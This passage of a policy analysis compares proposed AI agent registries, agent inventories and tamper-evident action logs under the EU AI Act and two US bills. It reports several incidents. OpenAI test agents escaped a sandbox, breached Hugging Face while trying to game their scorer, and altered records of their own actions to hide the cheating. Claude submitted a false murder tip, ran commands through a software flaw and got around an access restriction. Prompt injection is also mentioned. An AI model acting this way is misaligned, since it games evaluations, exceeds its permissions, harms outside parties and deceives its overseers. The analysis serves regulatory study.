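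The Supervisor's job is limited to personal data, though, and Article 71 does not make any outside body responsible for the register's accuracy or completeness. The Commission's AI Office also has exclusive power, with some exceptions, to supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission would therefore both run the register and enforce the rules for many popular agents. This may help the AI Office notice missing entries, but it also gives the Commission less reason to publicise failures in its own database.

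### A shopping agent and a hiring agent

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Whether an agent is high-risk depends largely on the provider's intended use.

Suppose Ana, whose agent booked the flight to Oslo, now uses a shopping agent to buy walking boots. Shopping is not among the eight areas, so a provider that sells the agent only for shopping does not have to register, and neither does Ana. If the agent orders forty pairs by mistake, the shop will find neither Ana nor the provider in the register.

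A recruitment agent that reads applications, ranks candidates and emails rejections falls under employment, one of the eight high-risk areas listed in the EU AI Act. Its provider could not use the exemption from high-risk status, because the Act always treats a system in these areas as high-risk if it profiles people. The provider would have to register the agent's purpose, the data it uses and how it works.

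If a city council had used the agent, a rejected applicant could find the council's entry, follow the link to the provider and read the summaries of the two assessments. If a private company had used it, the applicant could find the product but not the company's use of it. Either way, the register would not show the rejection itself, or that the agent had turned down everyone with a career break.

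The register does not record what AI systems do. An entry changes only when the provider or public authority updates it. The Act separately requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but the logs stay with them. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Even if running a vending machine were a high-risk use, a register like this one would contain nothing about those losses.

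General-purpose agents are harder to classify, because the same agent might buy boots and rank job applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. This could bring many more agents into the register, including the one Ana uses to buy boots if its provider sells it as a general-purpose assistant. The consultation closed on 23 June, and IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reported that it was unclear when the Commission would finalise the text.

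A business can also turn an ordinary agent into a high-risk one by changing its intended purpose to hiring. The business then legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties, including registration. A small firm that sets up a general assistant to sort its job applications may well not realise this.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules for individual models or systems will probably miss risks that arise once agents are in use. The register can therefore lead a victim to the maker of a listed product but not to the principal of a particular agent. It intrudes very little on private life, so it would easily pass the balance question of the proportionality test, but it would struggle to meet the suitability requirement as a means of tracing agents. Estonia is dealing with agents in a separate national bill.

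### What the Digital Omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 27 July. The Commission had proposed ending registration for systems that their providers consider exempt. According to the law firm Cooley, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected this. The final text calls registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

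Lawmakers deleted two fields from the entries for exempt systems. One summarized the provider's reasons for thinking that the system was not high-risk, and the other listed the EU countries where it was available. The public will still see which exemption a provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks it applies. This is a serious loss because a provider that wrongly exempts itself avoids most of the Act's other duties, and outsiders now have less information to help them spot the mistake. Providers must still write down their full assessment, and national authorities can ask for it. Article 49 still refers to one of the deleted fields in its rules for the closed section.

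### Does the duty to register apply yet?

The Omnibus postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Whether it also postponed registration depends on how the Act is organised:

1. The Act's general starting date is 2 August 2026.
2. For systems in the eight areas, the Omnibus moved Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.
3. Article 49, which contains the duty to register, is in Section 5 of that chapter, and the Omnibus did not move it.

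On this reading, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* also treats it as formally applicable from that date. *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026) is more cautious, reporting that the text could imply this.

Providers, however, have good arguments that they need not register systems before December 2027. The article that defines high-risk systems is in Section 1, which does not apply until then, so a company can say that no system is yet legally high-risk and there is nothing to register. Section 3, which has also been delayed, contains the general list of providers' duties. The Act's standard fines attach to that list, which repeats the duty to register.

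The Act applies to high-risk systems that went on sale before the "date of application" of the high-risk chapter only if their design later changes significantly, but that chapter no longer has a single date. If December 2027 is the one that counts, the provider of a recruitment agent launched in 2026 might never have to register it. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, making this point about hiring systems in general. According to a recital to the Omnibus, if one unit is sold in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early. Systems intended for public authorities have less leeway, and their providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030.

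The literal reading fits the text of Article 49 better, but an authority would struggle to punish a company for not using a database that is not ready. The Commission's website for the database is labelled "POC", presumably for "proof of concept", although its welcome page describes the official database as already established. In July 2026 Henning reported that the Commission would set up the register only in mid-to-late 2027, so a provider that wants to comply now has no working database for registering its system.

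## The proposed agent registry at the US Federal Trade Commission

The registry that Senator Mark Warner has proposed for the United States would list the companies behind consumer agents, whereas the European register lists AI products. Companies would sign up to gain access to the largest online platforms.

Warner published the AI AGENT Act as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. It is mainly a competition bill, and its stated purposes include making it cheaper for consumers to switch between online services. Customers of a platform with more than 50 million US users could appoint a "custodial user agent", which they expressly authorise, within limits, and can dismiss at any time. The platform would have to let the agent shop, post and change account settings on the same terms as the customer. The agent would owe the customer duties of loyalty and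 care.

The introduced bill probably differs little from the draft. The U.S. Senate record lists it at 25 pages, the same length as the draft, and its list of cited statutes matches the draft's. The main provisions in Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the bill also match the draft's, with one possible exception concerning people who run their own agents.

### From registration to removal

Under the U.S. Senate discussion draft, a provider would go through these steps:

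1. The provider registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before any of its agents uses a platform's interface. The FTC may let providers register by self-attestation, which means that they declare their own compliance.
2. Within 180 days, the FTC or a certification body evaluates the registration. A certification body is a private organisation that the FTC has recognised as fit to assess agents.
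3. A customer authorises the agent, and the platform verifies the request. The FTC would write the rules for this, and the standards body NIST would find or develop technical standards for checking an agent's identity and registration.
4. The agent acts on the platform with no more access than the customer has.
5. The platform can shut the agent out if its provider has not registered, if it repeatedly facilitates fraud, or if the customer withdraws consent. It can also refuse agents that fail its published privacy and security standards.
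6. The FTC can deregister a provider that breaks the rules, after which every large platform may turn its agents away.

The draft does not make clear whether an agent has to wait for the evaluation. Access depends on registration, and the evaluation comes later, so on a literal reading a provider could declare itself compliant and have agents in people's accounts the next day. Sen. Mark Warner seems to intend a stricter rule. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a summary by his office, describes the certifiers' work as "pre-vetting", and his office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) promises a registry quick enough to approve new services. A required wait could delay a new company's first customer by half a year, but without one, a dishonest company could operate in people's shopping accounts for that long before anyone examines it.

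It is also unclear how much misconduct would lead to a provider losing its registration. One clause lets the FTC remove any provider whose agent "has violated" the duties, while another attributes an agent's violations to its provider only when they form a pattern or practice. The summary from Warner's office refers to repeat violations. If a single violation is enough, one bad purchase could put a provider with a million customers out of business.

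The registry would hold little personal data if only companies registered. But the draft does not specify what a registration must contain or whether the public could search the registry. The FTC would have to decide both.

### What registration would prove

Warner's office justifies registration by pointing to Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained data on Facebook users and their friends through a personality quiz called "This Is Your Digital Life". The office argues that registration would keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful software.

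Registration would have helped with Cambridge Analytica, but less than this suggests. The quiz's maker could have lied in its attestations. The draft would have made the later use of the data plainly illegal and given the FTC a registered company to fine, but someone would first have had to discover the misuse.

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, doubts that anybody can yet check what Senator Warner's draft bill asks for. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) explains that the bill's duties depend on reliable records of what an agent did and why. It is easy to record that an agent bought a pair of boots but not why it chose them, because a model's written account of its reasoning may not reflect what produced the choice. When several agents deal with one another, investigators may be unable to trace a bad result to any one of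 them. Goodman does not consider these gaps fatal to the bill, because Congress could push the science of auditing forward, but she thinks they are probably why Warner began with a discussion draft.

The duty of loyalty is also hard to enforce. It resembles a fiduciary duty, which obliges a doctor or a lawyer to put the client's interests first. Suppose Ana asks her agent for good walking boots, and it picks a pair that costs 15 dollars more than a similar one and earns its provider a commission. The agent may have favoured its provider, or it may have inferred from her past orders that she cares about durability. Goodman notes that shoppers weigh price against quality, status and ethics, often inconsistently, and that an honest wrong guess will be hard to tell from self-dealing. A certifier who tested the agent with invented customers would face the same problem.

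An agent with a valid registration can also do harm if someone manipulates it. Davis Wright Tremaine warns of prompt injection, in which an agent treats text on a web page as an instruction from its user. A seller could use it to trigger purchases or extract personal information. The registry also would not have covered the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents, which Warner cited when he launched the bill, because those agents were not acting for consumers through an authorised interface.

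The bill does less than Hadfield's scheme or the A-corp would for people who deal with someone else's agent. Only the user has a right to see an agent's records, so a seller who lost money could not demand them under the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address when an agent can legally bind its user or who bears the loss when it exceeds its instructions. If someone asks an agent for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive one than they expected, the dispute would fall under existing payment and contract law. The draft leaves harms to businesses and the government to a working group of federal agencies, which would develop proposals on fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes.

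### A person who runs their own agent

Suppose Ben, a hobbyist in Ohio, downloads an open model and sets it up to order cat food whenever the price drops on a marketplace with 60 million US customers. Because the draft would treat him as a provider, his choice of software would determine whether the government holds a file on him:

| | Ben subscribes to a company's agent | Ben runs his own agent |
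|---|---|---|
| Who registers with the FTC | The company | Ben |
| Who declares that the agent follows the rules | The company | Ben |
| Who holds the record of what the agent did | The company | Ben |
| Who else knows what he bought | The marketplace | The marketplace |
| Whom the agent must serve loyally | Ben | Ben, who is also its provider |

Running an agent at home gives Ben more privacy, since no company sees his instructions or keeps his logs, but under the draft it would also put his name in a federal registry, which using a company's agent would not. Most of the duties make little sense in his case. He would have to keep records and make them available to himself, attest that his software will not sell his data without his knowledge, and possibly pay a certifier to assess the result.

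As with Ana's flight, the registry entry would barely help with tracing, because the agent acts through an account in Ben's name. The draft therefore does badly here on the necessity question in the proportionality test, because a token from the marketplace showing that the account holder approved the agent would give the same assurance without a federal record.

The best argument for including people like Ben is that an exemption would be easy to abuse. A company could distribute an app that runs on each customer's phone, claim that every customer operates their own agent, and register nobody. This is close to the Cambridge Analytica case, in which users installed the harmful software themselves. Someone with a thousand stolen accounts could also claim to be a thousand hobbyists. A narrower exemption could cover people who use an agent only with their own accounts, but still require anyone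 who distributes a ready-made agent to register.

The draft applies to anyone who "operates or offers" an agent, and it is not obvious whether that includes volunteers who publish an agent's code for free. If it does, they would need to take reasonable measures to ensure that every copy obeys the rules, although they cannot see who runs the copies or how people have altered them. Some would probably stop publishing. If it does not, the duty falls on every person who downloads the code. A company that sells a closed product would face neither problem, so the draft puts open software at a disadvantage, which seems an odd result for a bill about competition.

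Warner may have changed this before he introduced the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine reads S. 5051 as assuming that consumers will get their agents from third-party providers, and the firm's account of registration does not mention people who run their own. Deleting the clause might not be enough to help Ben, because the draft gives users a right to appoint agents that a compliant provider offers. If Ben did not count as a provider, the marketplace might not have to admit his agent. He would need an express right to use his own agent, with or without a registration.

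He could also let the agent shop through his own browser, which the bill does not cover. He would then avoid registration but lose the right of access, and the marketplace could try to block him.

### What agents could do with personal data

The privacy rules are the strongest part of the draft bill. An agent could collect, use and share personal data only as far as its task reasonably requires. It could not sell the data or use it for advertising, behavioural profiling or any other secondary commercial purpose. No contract, terms of service or user consent could waive these limits. This avoids the usual weakness of American privacy notices, which people accept without reading.

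Warner's office expects providers to earn money from fees instead. The office would also allow affiliate links, if the agent does not put commissions ahead of its user, and contextual advertising, which is based on what someone is looking at rather than on a profile of them. Contextual advertising is hard to reconcile with the draft, which treats information linked to a particular person as protected data. If Ana asks for flights to Oslo and her agent shows her an advert for an Oslo hotel, it has used her request for advertising.

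The agent would also have to record its actions in real time and show the user the records on request. The user can have records deleted, but the draft mentions this only as an exception to the duty to show them, and it sets no deadline for deleting the rest. Most people never change a default setting, so a provider would probably build up years of purchases, messages and account changes for each customer. These logs would help Ana if her agent misbehaved, but they would also be useful to anyone else who wanted to know what she had been doing.

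The draft covers government access to the logs in much less detail. Read literally, the ban on sharing data beyond what the task requires would stop a provider from volunteering records to the police. But the draft contains no rules on warrants, subpoenas or emergencies, and a provider that receives a court order will normally obey it. The draft would give users no right to learn that the police had asked for their records. It also leaves existing federal privacy and security law unchanged. That includes two laws written long before AI agents could read email and pay bills: the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which limits federal access to bank records, and the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which requires phone companies to make wiretaps possible.

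The FTC itself would regularly assess whether agents comply, which could involve reading their logs. The draft sets no specific limit on how the agency may later use those logs or on sharing them with another department. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how federal agencies share files on individuals, but it has many exceptions. A rule against using registry or audit data for unrelated investigations would reduce the risk of function creep while barely affecting the bill's purpose.

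A fraudster could also tell his agent to erase its records as it went along, and the provider would have no duty to keep them for the victims. The lack of such a duty makes sense in this bill, where the records exist to protect users from providers, but it would be a serious flaw in a law that relied on them to trace wrongdoers.

### Certifiers and the people who pay them

The certification bodies could do much of the checking. They would publish their own standards, which would have to match or exceed the legal duties, and periodically assess agents against them. They could also evaluate new registrations in place of the FTC. A provider with a certificate in good standing would have a "rebuttable presumption" of compliance, meaning it would be assumed to have followed the rules unless the FTC showed otherwise.

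Because a certificate gives this much protection, it matters who pays the certifier. The draft bars the FTC from recognising a body that a single agent provider or large platform owns or controls, or that gets most of its revenue from one of them. This prevents a company from setting up its own certifier, but it still allows a certifier to depend on the industry as a whole. A body that gets 30 percent of its income from each of three providers would pass the test, although 90 percent of its money comes from companies it is supposed to judge.

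Certifiers might be diligent, but if providers can choose among them, each certifier has an incentive to be a little easier to satisfy than its rivals, even if no single customer pressures it. TRUSTe's unchecked privacy seals are a warning of this risk. The draft sets no penalty for a certifier that approves a bad agent and does not specify how the FTC would withdraw recognition.

Congress could fix most of this while keeping private certifiers. It could cap the total share of their revenue that comes from the industry, but the rest would have to come from elsewhere, probably from taxpayers. It could also require providers to pay into a common fund and have the FTC assign certifiers and pay them from it, so that no provider could choose its own certifier. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the FTC would set requirements for certification bodies under the bill as introduced, so the agency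 might be able to fix part of the problem itself.

### Who supervises the FTC?

The draft places more oversight on the platforms than on the FTC, which would run the registry. A platform that refuses an agent on privacy or security grounds must explain its decision to the provider and the FTC, and give the provider time, provisionally 14 days, to fix the problem. The provider can then appeal to the FTC, which may overrule the platform if the refusal was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information the platform submitted. Reports on refusals become public once personal and business-sensitive details are removed, so outsiders could see whether one platform refused far more agents than the others.

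The appeal test is fairly generous to the platform, which only has to point to adequate support for its decision. The reporting and appeal rules also apply only to refusals under the platform's privacy and security standards. A platform that instead accused an agent of repeatedly facilitating fraud could apparently cut it off without a public report or time to fix the problem, leaving the provider to file an ordinary complaint with the FTC.

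When the FTC itself removes a provider, the draft leaves the procedure to the agency and does not mention an appeal. The provider could presumably sue, but its agents might be barred from every large platform during the case. The FTC also would not have to publish how many registrations it rejected, how long it took or why it deregistered anyone. This information would be easy to add to the public reports, and a journalist or a rival would need it to notice that the agency was treating some companies worse than others.

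This matters more since the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter (2026), which upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. Goodman argues that consumer protection must now account for a more politicised FTC, and that the registration requirement may assume the agency is more independent than it is. As with Hadfield's off-switch, a government could use deregistration against a provider it disliked, in this case by pressing the FTC to find that an agent had ignored its users' "reasonable expectations". That phrase is broad enough to support a case against almost anyone, and removal from every large platform at once would hurt a provider much more than a fine. Requiring court approval before a deregistration takes effect, except in emergencies, would reduce the danger.

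The FTC may also struggle with the volume of work. Within a year of enactment, it would have to write the main regulations, build the verification system, set up the working group and start evaluating registrations, with 180 days to evaluate each one. The draft provides no extra money for this work. If hobbyists like Ben had to register, thousands of tiny operators could join the same queue as companies that handle millions of people's accounts. An overloaded agency would probably rely heavily on self-attestation and certifiers, so the weakness of the independence rule would matter more.

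In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, an opinion piece of October 2026, Zweifel-Keegan writes that companies are already liable under consumer protection law for what their agents do. The FTC can therefore pursue a known company without a registry. He also recalls that Andrew Ferguson, now the agency's chair, dissented two years earlier when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. Ferguson warned that punishing a developer because others could misuse a general-purpose tool would chill innovation. The agency could enforce the same law very differently depending on who leads it.

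### Small firms: access and paperwork

Warner presents the bill as a way to stop the biggest technology companies from controlling agents as they came to control social media. His office promises that startups will compete with those companies "on equal terms". At present, a marketplace can keep out other companies' agents while promoting its own. Under the draft, a platform with its own agent would have to give rivals a functionally equivalent interface, publish its fees and usage limits, and justify any fee by the cost and risk of providing access. It would have to give competitors the interface's documentation within 120 days of enactment.

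Earlier rules that opened closed networks encouraged competition. Goodman cites the 1968 Carterfone decision, in which the US communications regulator required telephone monopolies to let customers connect other companies' equipment, and the 1996 law that let people keep their phone number when they changed provider. More recent attempts have gone less well. Congress never passed Warner's ACCESS Act, first introduced in 2019, which would have let users delegate control of their accounts to outside services. The 2025 version applied to communications platforms with more than 100 million monthly US users, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office (2025), so the new bill would reach smaller platforms. The EU has a similar rule for its largest platforms, but Goodman reports that it has been difficult to enforce against Meta and Apple.

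Registration supports opening up platforms in this way. Platforms have a legitimate reason to fear unknown software in their customers' accounts, but it is harder for them to refuse a listed and accountable provider on vague security grounds. For a small, little-known company, registering might be the cheapest way to earn some trust. This is a better argument for registration than the claim that it will catch criminals, since honest startups are the ones with something to gain from signing up.

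The costs would be harder on startups than on large companies, though. A startup would have to keep detailed logs, meet each large platform's security standards and possibly pay for certification, while a large company could spread the same expenses over millions of customers. The draft counts each affected user as a separate violation when the FTC sets a fine, so a faulty update affecting 20,000 people would count as 20,000 violations. The presumption of compliance would also favor companies that could afford a certificate. The ban on advertising with user data would rule out the usual way of funding a free service. A large firm could fund a free agent from its other businesses, but a startup would have to charge from the first day.

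The FTC could reduce the burden by making self-attestation cheap and quick, but platforms would then learn less from an entry about the company behind an agent. Varying the checks by what an agent can do might work better. The draft already lets the FTC set special terms for sensitive commercial settings, so an agent that only compares prices could register with a short form, while one that moves money would need an assessment before it started operating.

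PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026), citing The Information, reports that some platforms object to outside agents because the agents would cost them advertising revenue. It adds that Amazon changed its code to keep them out, although its chief executive was open to working with them. Davis Wright Tremaine expects loyal agents to ignore adverts and impulse offers, which would weaken a large part of the online economy. The firm also raises a more respectable objection, that compulsory access could give attackers more ways into a platform.

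Public support for the bill is thin so far. Sen. Mark Warner is the only sponsor in the Senate record. The endorsements his office released with his July package cover his bills on data centres, workers and doctoral training, but not the AI AGENT Act.

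## Agent inventories and action logs in the US Stop Rogue AI Act

Warner's registry would list the companies whose agents consumers choose to use. Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, deals with agents already running inside organisations, including agents that nobody there approved. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced it on 9 September 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company.

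### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, in an environment meant to have no internet connection. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were working under reduced safeguards. They found a way out and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a large online library of AI models and datasets. There they reached some internal datasets and several credentials, as Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes.

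Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 700 took part. The research groups METR and Redwood Research, which studied the incident at OpenAI's request, traced the attack to the test the agents were taking. The agents had already worked out how to produce answers without properly solving the problems, and were looking for information about the automatic scorer so they could get it to accept those answers.

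OpenAI knew for weeks that its models could reach the internet, but it learned about the break-in after Hugging Face did:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Models in testing reach the open internet | An internal OpenAI team |
| 8 July | The main phase of the attack begins | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents are inside Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, which detects them within days |
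| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent system broke in | The public, but not whose agents they were |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI still thinks of itself as a possible victim |
| 19–20 July | An internal alert leads OpenAI to evidence against its own agents | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI accepts responsibility in public | Everyone |

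Most of these dates come from Forlini's summary of the report OpenAI released on 26 August. The May date comes from Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. An earlier Reuters account, *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), puts the first contact between the companies at around 20 July. That date and 17 July may both be right, since on 17 July OpenAI was only asking as a customer. Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI admitted its involvement.

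### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On Saturday 18 July, the weekend when OpenAI's staff were finding clues in their logs, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which belonged to the police department's site for unsolved cases. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields blank.

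The website marked the message as spam, so investigators never received it. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, and then found it in the site's records. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and notified the police nine days later, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

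Anthropic had prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. But The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions did not mention forms in general. The blank name field is consistent with these instructions, since a name would have been personal data.

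The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. On the same day, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

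### What the bill would require

The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct NIST to publish standards within a year of enactment, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. Axios and the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer between them describe what the standards would cover:

- An organisation would keep a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents" on its systems. In practice this means a list that software keeps up to date, unlike a spreadsheet that somebody fills in once a year.
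- It would verify who built and who operates each agent, using better evidence than the vendor's word.
- It would watch agents in real time for data theft, hidden instructions and behaviour outside their approved limits, and keep tamper-proof logs of what they do.
- It would be able to refuse or withdraw an agent's access at any moment.

The standards would bind only federal agencies and contractors. Axios describes the contractors' duty a little more weakly, as a push for those bidding for new deals to meet the standards. But a contractor might well require its own suppliers to meet them too.

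A week after the bill's sponsors say they introduced it, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it among bills that lawmakers had announced but not formally introduced.

Gottheimer describes the bill as putting "a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country", according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*. He also compares it to a number plate, which lets someone whose car has been rear-ended find out who is responsible. The number plate comparison is misleading because a state issues the plates and keeps the list, and the police can look up any car on it. Under the bill, as its sponsors describe it, each organisation would keep its own list of the agents on its network, so an outsider harmed by an agent would have no list to check.

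Private lists have a privacy advantage over a national register. No registry operator would hold the names of everyone who uses an agent, and a thief would have to break into many organisations to collect the same data. But nobody outside an organisation would routinely check whether its list is complete.

Some of the bill's backers want agent identities that work across organisations. GoDaddy, which sells web addresses, wants open standards that show which agent is acting, who is behind it and whether its credentials are valid. Infoblox, a network company, praises the bill for promoting agent discovery methods built on the domain name system, the internet's address book for websites. Both companies have a commercial interest in this design. Looking up agents this way would also create a new kind of trace, because whoever runs the server that answers a look-up can see who is asking about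 which agent.

### Guidance and directories that already exist

NIST has already begun related work. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and in the same month NIST's cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how organisations could apply existing identity and authorisation standards to agents. The bill would give NIST a deadline, and there would be a group of buyers and sellers who could not ignore the result.

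Singapore's voluntary guidance goes further. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations assess an agent's risks before using it, limit the tools and data it can reach, and make particular people answerable for it. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Naming a department helps protect privacy. If the inventory lists the accounts department, for example, the company knows where to go when something breaks without keeping a file on the clerk who set up the agent.

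Large companies can also buy much of this already. In November 2025, Microsoft announced Agent 365, which gives a firm's IT staff a list of the firm's agents with their permissions and activity. Such a list is most complete for agents that staff build with the vendor's tools or deliberately add, and it may miss an agent that an employee runs on a personal laptop. With a common NIST format, a company could merge the lists from several vendors and notice what none of them covers.

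### Would any of this have helped?

OpenAI would have learned little from an inventory about which agents it was running, since it had started them itself. A record of what each agent was allowed to access would have been more useful, because software could then have raised an alarm as soon as an agent reached the internet without permission. But OpenAI's staff noticed this happening in May, and similar tests were still running in July. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

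An intruder like the one at Hugging Face would not add itself to the inventory, but a complete list of approved agents would make anything else on the network suspicious. Hugging Face caught the break-in within days anyway, largely with its own AI tools. A hospital or a water company might not have, and that is the strongest argument for the bill. Lawler makes the same point when he says that pausing AI development would not produce an inventory of the agents already on a hospital's network.

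Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own logs, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but still could not tell whose model was responsible. The evidence was in OpenAI's logs, which nobody had read closely enough, so more logging would not have solved the problem. People familiar with OpenAI's methods told Reuters that it runs many evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data.

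The argument for making the logs tamper-proof is stronger, because investigators cannot rely on a log that the agent under investigation can edit. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had run a large project to alter the records of their own actions, to hide what the scorer might treat as cheating.

A public register would have helped least. The model that led the attack was an unreleased research prototype, which few of the proposed registers would list, and an agent that escapes from a test is very unlikely to present a valid identifier. Even perfect identification would have spared Hugging Face only about a week of uncertainty. Requiring AI companies to search their own logs promptly when someone reports an attack by an unknown agent might have shortened that week by a few days without reducing anyone's privacy.

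The result is almost the reverse in Philadelphia. The police would not have listed Claude in an inventory, because it only visited a public website. Both sides had logs, since the police site had stored the message and Anthropic could later quote it. But an identifier could have helped. Nothing suggests the model was trying to hide its origin, so Anthropic could have attached a code to all its test traffic, and the website could have used that code to reject the form or show the police whom to call.

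This would work only for companies willing to label their agents. A tip line could not close the gap by requiring everyone to identify themselves, because frightened witnesses use it when they do not want to give a name. The new notification requirement could have shortened the nine days between Anthropic's discovery and its call to the police, but not the 72 days before the discovery.

### What an action log gives away

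An agent that is any use needs access to private things. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) mentions email, shopping accounts and credit cards. Suppose that one Tuesday morning, the log of Ana's agent looks like this:

- 8:10, searched mailbox for "test results"
- 8:12, opened a letter from a clinic
- 8:15, moved a work meeting to Friday
- 8:20, paid 140 euros to a specialist
- 8:31, looked up the rules on sick pay

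No entry contains a diagnosis, but anyone who reads all five will guess that Ana is ill and is thinking about time off work. Her bank would see only the payment, the clinic only its own letter, and her colleagues only that a meeting had moved, but the log contains all of this. It may also include what other people wrote to her, although they never agreed to let an agent store it.

An agent's action log at work also records what staff do. It can show when a payroll clerk gave the agent its first instruction of the day, how long she was away at lunch and how often the agent had to correct her figures. It may also show that she asked the agent to explain parental leave or summarise a union newsletter. The sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act are worried about agents that employees start without permission, so any search for those agents also involves finding out which employees used them.

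Companies have good reasons to monitor the AI agents their employees use. An employee who connects an unknown agent to the payroll system could expose everyone's salary. But a manager who gets the log to stop data theft may later use it to decide whom to promote. This is small-scale function creep, and an affected employee would find it hard to prove.

The sponsors' release does not mention who could read the logs or how long an organisation would keep them, so NIST might have to settle both. Possible readers include the employer's security team, the company that sells it the monitoring software, auditors and, with a court order, the police. A sensible standard would let the security team read a session's log only after an alert or a specific complaint, keep personnel managers out, and record every time somebody reads a log. Federal agencies would need these limits most, because the employer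 there is the government.

How long to keep the logs is a harder question. Deleting them after 30 days would protect Ana well, but Anthropic would have had no record of the Philadelphia tip when it looked for one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a worse example, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January and Anthropic found out only in August. A firm that kept its logs for six months, the minimum for high-risk systems in the EU, might have deleted the evidence by then.

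One compromise is to keep a log's full contents briefly and an outline for longer. The outline might record only that an agent submitted a form to a particular website at 11:27 pm on 18 July. That would have been enough for Anthropic to notice the problem and call the police, who still had the message. Ana's outline would still name the clinic's website, so this method would reduce the intrusion but not end it. A log of tests also reveals much less about people's private lives than a log of customers' errands, so there is no reason to give them the same time limit.

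### Tamper-proof storage and the right to deletion

People in the EU can ask an organisation to erase their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when it no longer needs the data. Some US states, such as California, give consumers a similar right. A tamper-proof log conflicts with these rights because it is designed to prevent erasure.

The usual way to protect a log relies on a hash, a short code that software calculates from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different code. Each entry in the log gets a code that depends on the entry and on the code before it, where H stands for the calculation:

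- code 1 = H(entry 1)
- code 2 = H(entry 2, code 1)
- code 3 = H(entry 3, code 2)

If somebody changes entry 1 to hide a payment, code 1 no longer matches it. Recalculating code 1 does not help, because code 2 then fails, and so on to the end of the log. The log is tamper-evident, which means the method exposes changes but does not prevent them. Removing an entry also breaks the chain, so if Ana gets the 8:12 entry erased, an auditor cannot tell whether it was removed at her lawful request or as part of a cover-up.

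The solution is to keep the contents out of the chain:

1. The software stores what the agent did in an ordinary database, together with a long random number for each entry.
2. It calculates a receipt from the two, receipt = H(contents, random number), and builds the chain from the receipts alone.
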